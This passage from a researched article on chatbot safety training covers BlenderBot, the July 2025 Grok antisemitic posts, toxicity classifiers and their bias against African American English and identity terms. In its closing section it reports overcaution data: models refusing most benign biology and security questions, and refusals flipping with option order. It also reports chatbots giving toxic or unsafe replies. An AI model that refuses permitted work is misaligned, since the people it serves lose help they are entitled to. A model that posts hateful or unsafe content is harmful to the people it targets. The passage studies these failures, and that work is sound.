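Learning from general feedback made the chatbot better but no safer. Adding a penalty on unsafe replies made it only slightly safer and made its conversation much worse. Xu and colleagues found that the penalized chatbot often wrote incoherent messages even though ordinary training continued alongside the penalty, perhaps because it had too few examples of what to write when a subject was sensitive.

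Baked-in safety, a 2020 method that replaces unsafe replies in the training data with stock ones, made nearly all of the chatbot's replies safe. With a single stock reply, the chatbot used it far too often. Varying the reply and mentioning the user's topic helped, and negative training that penalized stock replies in harmless conversations removed most of the remaining problem. Negative training was therefore more useful for preventing unnecessary caution than for preventing abuse.

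The safety figures are probably too high, because the same classifier selected the unsafe examples for training and scored the results. It would presumably rate every stock reply as safe, however unhelpful.

The developers also retrained the separate safety classifier on messages from the public website. Its F1 on unsafe messages from the site rose from 51.4 to 98.4. The first score is low partly because the old classifier had been filtering replies on the website, so the unsafe replies in the data were ones it had missed. On the difficult "Build it Break it Fix it" messages, F1 fell from 86.2 to 78.7.

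The team trained the full-size chatbot with three rounds of CRINGE. Following Ju and colleagues, they discarded replies liked by users who had sent unsafe messages. Crowdworkers then rated 94.4% of the chatbot's replies good, up from 85.3%, and 0.4% inappropriate, down from 1.3%. These replies came from 213 conversations that had been safe up to that point, so the test shows little about how the chatbot responds to provocation.

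On the public website, the share of replies that users flagged as inappropriate fell from 0.15% to 0.07%. The comparison covered only 957 conversations in total, too few to rule out chance when flags were so rare.

### Grok in July 2025

In a more recent failure with a different cause, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted a series of antisemitic messages on 8 July 2025. xAI first responded by deleting posts and blocking hate speech before Grok published it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). Blocking hate speech before publication is the same kind of safeguard as the check on BlenderBot 3's replies.

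Outsiders could then only guess at the cause. Computer scientist Talia Ringer, quoted in *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, suspected an early release of a new model and thought a proper fix would probably require retraining.

xAI later blamed instructions instead. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports its explanation that an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was active for 16 hours. The company said that the underlying language model was not the cause, though Musk also described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts", which is at least partly a matter of training.

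If xAI's account is right, the same model could behave acceptably or write antisemitic posts depending on the instructions it received before replying, so its training had not made such posts unlikely enough to prevent them when the instructions changed. xAI had also blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the instructions for an earlier incident, in which Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. After the July incident, the company removed the old instructions, reorganised the surrounding software and published the new instructions.

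## What outside tests found about hostile users and biased classifiers

Developers have to identify bad replies before they can filter, block or penalise them, and most of these experiments used an automatic classifier to do this. Facebook's researchers trained their own, and many others used Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

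In 2021 and 2022, researchers outside the BlenderBot team examined how often such classifiers are wrong and how well methods that rely on them work. They tested filters, guards and guided decoding but not negative training, so the effect of a classifier's mistakes on negative training has to be calculated.

### False alarms after detoxification

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tried three ways to reduce toxic output from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, which continues a text instead of holding a conversation. The first was to filter the training data by Perspective score, and the strictest version kept only 22% of the documents. The second was a guard that used a separate classifier to pick an acceptable continuation from up to four written by the model. The third, PPLM, is a form of guided decoding that adjusts the network's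 internal activity as it writes.

The table shows how often Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic.

| | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest data filter | 41% | 17% |
| Guard | 31% | 5% |
| Guided decoding | 76% | 25% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

People then rated 300 continuations from each version, and their ratings also showed that the remedies had reduced toxicity. But their ratings differed from Perspective's for continuations it scored above 0.75, and the gap widened as the remedies got stronger. With the strongest remedies, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as likely toxic were harmless.

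Falling toxicity can produce this pattern by itself. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. If 1,000 of a model's 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 900 of them and 180 harmless ones, so 83% of its flags are right. If a remedy cuts the toxic texts to 50, it flags 45 of them and 199 harmless ones, so only 18% of its flags are right. The classifier's error rates haven't changed, but anyone who keeps tuning the model to lower the score is now mostly removing harmless text.

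Many of the false alarms involved mentions of identity. After the strictest filtering, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Classifiers also miss toxic text, as the one that graded Director did.

Perspective scores were also hard to compare over time, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without telling users which version they were getting. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, report that when researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The ranking of 37 language models on a standard toxicity test also changed. Some of the progress reported in those years could therefore be due to changes in Perspective.

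Hartmann and colleagues also object that researchers used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models, an overlap like the one in Facebook's tests of baked-in safety. Jigsaw is closing the service, whose last day will be 31 December 2026, and cites lower demand for a standalone tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*).

### Who loses most

Classifiers often mistake African American English for abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the early evidence. In 2019, one team found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in the dialect, and another found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. The bias came partly from the human labels, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect.

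In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. (Albert Xu, the first author, is not the Xu who led the BAD work.) PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

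Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity on African American English was initially about three times its perplexity on the same tweets in white-aligned English. With GeDi, a guided-decoding method with adjustable strength, the ratio rose to about 400 at a high setting. Director's formula also magnifies a classifier's bias. If its classifier head scores a harmless identity word at 0.5 and a neutral word at 0.9, then at γ = 5 the identity word's odds relative to the neutral word fall by a factor of about 19.

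Crowdworkers also compared the treated models' continuations of 100 prompts, half in each dialect, with those from the untreated GPT-2. All four methods lowered toxicity, but the treated models wrote worse continuations when the prompt was in African American English, and tended to change the subject. Some of the general loss in quality probably came from training on news-site comments and testing on tweets, as Xu, Pathak and colleagues acknowledge. That mismatch wouldn't easily explain the difference between dialects, though African American English may also differ more from the comments.

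They blame the training labels for two reasons. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect misjudge it, and much real abuse targets minorities, so the names of those groups appear disproportionately in toxic examples. A classifier can then learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar effect from filtering alone. Their unfiltered model predicted text about actors and actresses equally well, but filtering worsened its predictions more for text about actresses. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened those predictions the most.

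Perspective rated at least one of the filtered model's continuations as toxic 22% of the time for prompts in African American English, compared with 14% for white-aligned English. The study's human judges found no such gap, although they rated only 100 continuations in each dialect. Bias in Perspective probably accounts for some of the toxicity it measured.

Perplexity can also understate the damage a guard does. If a guard accepts a text with a probability of at least ε, the text's probability falls by a factor of at most 1/ε, so for a text of n tokens the loss per token rises by at most −log(ε)/n. A guard that rejected 99% of texts about actresses would hardly ever let users see such a text, but it could raise the loss per token on a 100-token text by only 0.046, or about 5% in perplexity.

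### One mistake in three places

In one of Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. The effect of such a mistake depends on how developers use the flag.

If developers use the classifier as a filter, they delete the flagged sentence before training. The model then learns a little less about how gay people write and are written about, and nobody notices the gap. Filtering by author makes this worse. If a classifier wrongly flagged 15% of the comments in some dialect, the 12% limit used in 2020 would exclude most people who write in it, along with all their acceptable comments.

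A guard doesn't change the model, but the user gets a stock reply whenever the user or the model writes a sentence it flags. This is insulting, but users can see it and complain, and developers can change the threshold the same day without retraining anything.

Using the sentence as a negative training example teaches the model to avoid the harmless words in it. How much damage this does depends on the loss function. Suppose 10 of every 100 training sentences beginning "I am a" continue with "gay", as do 90 of every 100 containing "lesbian and", and the classifier wrongly flags 30% of the sentences that continue this way. The table shows the probability the model ends up assigning to "gay" if developers delete the flagged sentences, or if they penalise the word in them with the same weight they give to good examples. It assumes the network can learn each context separately.

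| Context | No mistakes | Filter | Unlikelihood | Minimising log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a …" | 10% | 7.2% | 7.0% | 4.3% |
| "lesbian and …" | 90% | 86% | 63% | 78% |

Unlikelihood pushes a word down in proportion to the word's probability, so it does hardly more damage than deletion when the word is fairly rare, but is the most harmful of the three methods when the word is the obvious choice. If the classifier flagged half the sentences instead of three in ten, minimising log p would let each mistake cancel a good example, and the word would disappear from both contexts unless a stopping rule like He and Glass's prevented this.

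In a real network the contexts share parameters, so some of the loss would spread to other sentences. Developers would also have to retrain the model to repair it. Baked-in safety also trains the chatbot to change the subject when a user says "I am a gay man", and the chatbot keeps doing so even after the developers have replaced the classifier.

### Toxic replies to harmless messages

Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, tested publicly available chatbots without any involvement from their makers. They sent real posts from the forums 4chan and Reddit to the 90-million-parameter BlenderBot and to TwitterBot, a chatbot of over 700 million parameters fine-tuned on Twitter. Perspective labelled the posts and the replies. These rates come from their counts:

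| Posts from | Chatbot | Toxic replies to toxic posts | Toxic replies to harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, politics | BlenderBot | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| 4chan, politics | TwitterBot | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| Reddit, politics | BlenderBot | 6.5% | 1.2% |
| Reddit, politics | TwitterBot | 13.1% | 1.7% |
| Reddit, films | BlenderBot | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Reddit, films | TwitterBot | 8.1% | 1.0% |

Toxic posts were always more likely than harmless ones to get a toxic reply. But harmless posts are much more common, even on 4chan, where they drew 62% of BlenderBot's toxic replies. A filter that checked only the user's message would have missed all of those replies.

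In a second experiment, the team used messages that looked harmless but were likely to provoke a toxic reply. In the most effective of three sets, 10.6% of messages drew a toxic reply from a large BlenderBot model. The highest rate for DialoGPT was 10.7%. Ordinary safe messages from an existing test had drawn toxic replies less than 1% of the time.

They then tried three defences. The first was distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one and was not designed for safety. The second was fine-tuning on SaFeRDialogues, as Meta did for BlenderBot 3. The third was a guard made from Facebook's released safety classifier.

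| Large BlenderBot | Toxic replies, basic set | Toxic replies, worst of three sets |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Distilled to a smaller model | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuned on SaFeRDialogues | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| Safety classifier as a guard | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The guard did best, as it had in Facebook's own tests. It was less effective for DialoGPT, where up to 3.8% of the messages still drew a toxic reply. Si and colleagues consider it a serious loss of usefulness when people who write something harmless get no proper answer. But the user loses little if the blocked reply really was toxic.

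As in the BAD test, nobody had adapted the messages to the defended chatbot, so a persistent user would probably do better.

Perspective's labels on individual replies are also unreliable. Three of the researchers judged a sample of replies, and by majority vote found only 53% of those Perspective had flagged to be toxic. Perspective had also missed 36% of the replies they judged toxic. It flagged a reply that merely said something "makes you look silly", for example, but missed one in which the chatbot said it knew no successful Black people. The two kinds of error roughly cancel in the totals, so the overall rates may still be about right.

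### Bias in current classifiers

Newer safety classifiers are mostly language models given a written policy, so they could in principle take context into account. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs that the targeted groups have partly reclaimed. Members of those groups had judged whether each use was friendly or derogatory.

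None of the eight language models agreed with them reliably. Overall agreement scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance, and the results were worst for the slur reclaimed by Black communities. WildGuard, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged all the reclaimed uses as harmful.

The comparison puts the classifiers at a disadvantage. The annotators were asked to assume that the writer belonged to the group, while WildGuard received only the text. WildGuard was also designed for requests to chatbots rather than posts. But a classifier guarding a chatbot usually has no information about who the user is either.

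When Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy telling Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was acceptable, its F1 at spotting reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But it also became more lenient towards derogatory uses, and was not much better at telling the two apart.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied web text that at least one common training-data filter had flagged. They measured how often current guard models also flagged this text and compared the rates by whom it mentioned.

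| Guard | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept about 90% of what the filters and guards flagged. The rates alone don't show bias, because web pages that mention women or transgender people may more often be pornographic, and because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Still, text about the same groups would be removed twice, first from the training data and then from the chatbot's conversations.

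In preference training, a reward model's scores often determine which replies are discouraged, so a biased reward model is the closest current equivalent of mislabelled negative examples. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of replies in the original English and machine-translated into African American English. Every model was less accurate at identifying the reply people preferred in the translated pairs, by four percentage points on average. When a request for a partner's phone PIN was in mainstream English, one model gave the higher score to refusing, but when the request was in the dialect, it gave the higher score to revealing the PIN. The bias can therefore make a chatbot less safe, as well as less polite, for speakers of the dialect.

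All 17 reward models also scored the translated replies lower than the originals, but these lower scores may partly reflect clumsy translation. Speakers of the dialect had rated the translation method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On text written by people, nine models scored African American English higher, six scored it lower and two showed no significant difference.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on dialect and on an equal amount of random typing errors. The errors had little effect, so unfamiliar spelling probably doesn't fully explain the bias against dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 language models acting as annotators also rated speakers of African American English as more toxic.

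### Needless refusals

Current assistants seldom change the subject to an unrelated topic such as Gary Numan, but they do refuse harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a program. The Ubuntu chatbot in He and Glass's work had learned its death threats from the same kind of sentence.

Most models now handle such questions well. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the older tests of needless refusal as nearly saturated. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), newer model families mostly refused less than older ones, though newer versions of Google's Gemma refused more. Assigning a model a persona's race, gender or religion also changed how often it refused, but the choice of model had a larger effect. Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal"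 for Claude Fable 5 on subjects such as wellbeing and bias.

Biology and computer security are different because separate classifiers cover those subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) included only 12 benign biology questions, each asked five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of these attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

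The rates have since come down, at least on one benchmark. *GlobeBench* (2026), which asks models to simulate an environment in text, counted these refusals, nearly all of them triggered by restrictions on cyberattack content:

| Model | Items refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% |

Small changes to a prompt can still determine whether a model refuses. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Opus 5.5 had to choose between a gamble and a sure outcome. In one version of the task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble was listed first and 1% of the time when the sure outcome was. Its predecessor, Opus 5, never refused.

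Anthropic says it accepts some of these refusals on purpose. It set a wider "safety margin" for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and it expected to block more harmless requests. When Fable 5 blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. According to a statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of Fable sessions never needed this fallback. That is compatible with the benchmark results, since most people don't ask about viruses or software flaws, but biologists may need it more often.

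Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three levels of access with fewer blocks to security professionals who can show that they qualify. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A mistaken flag could therefore affect a person's later requests as well as the one that caused it.
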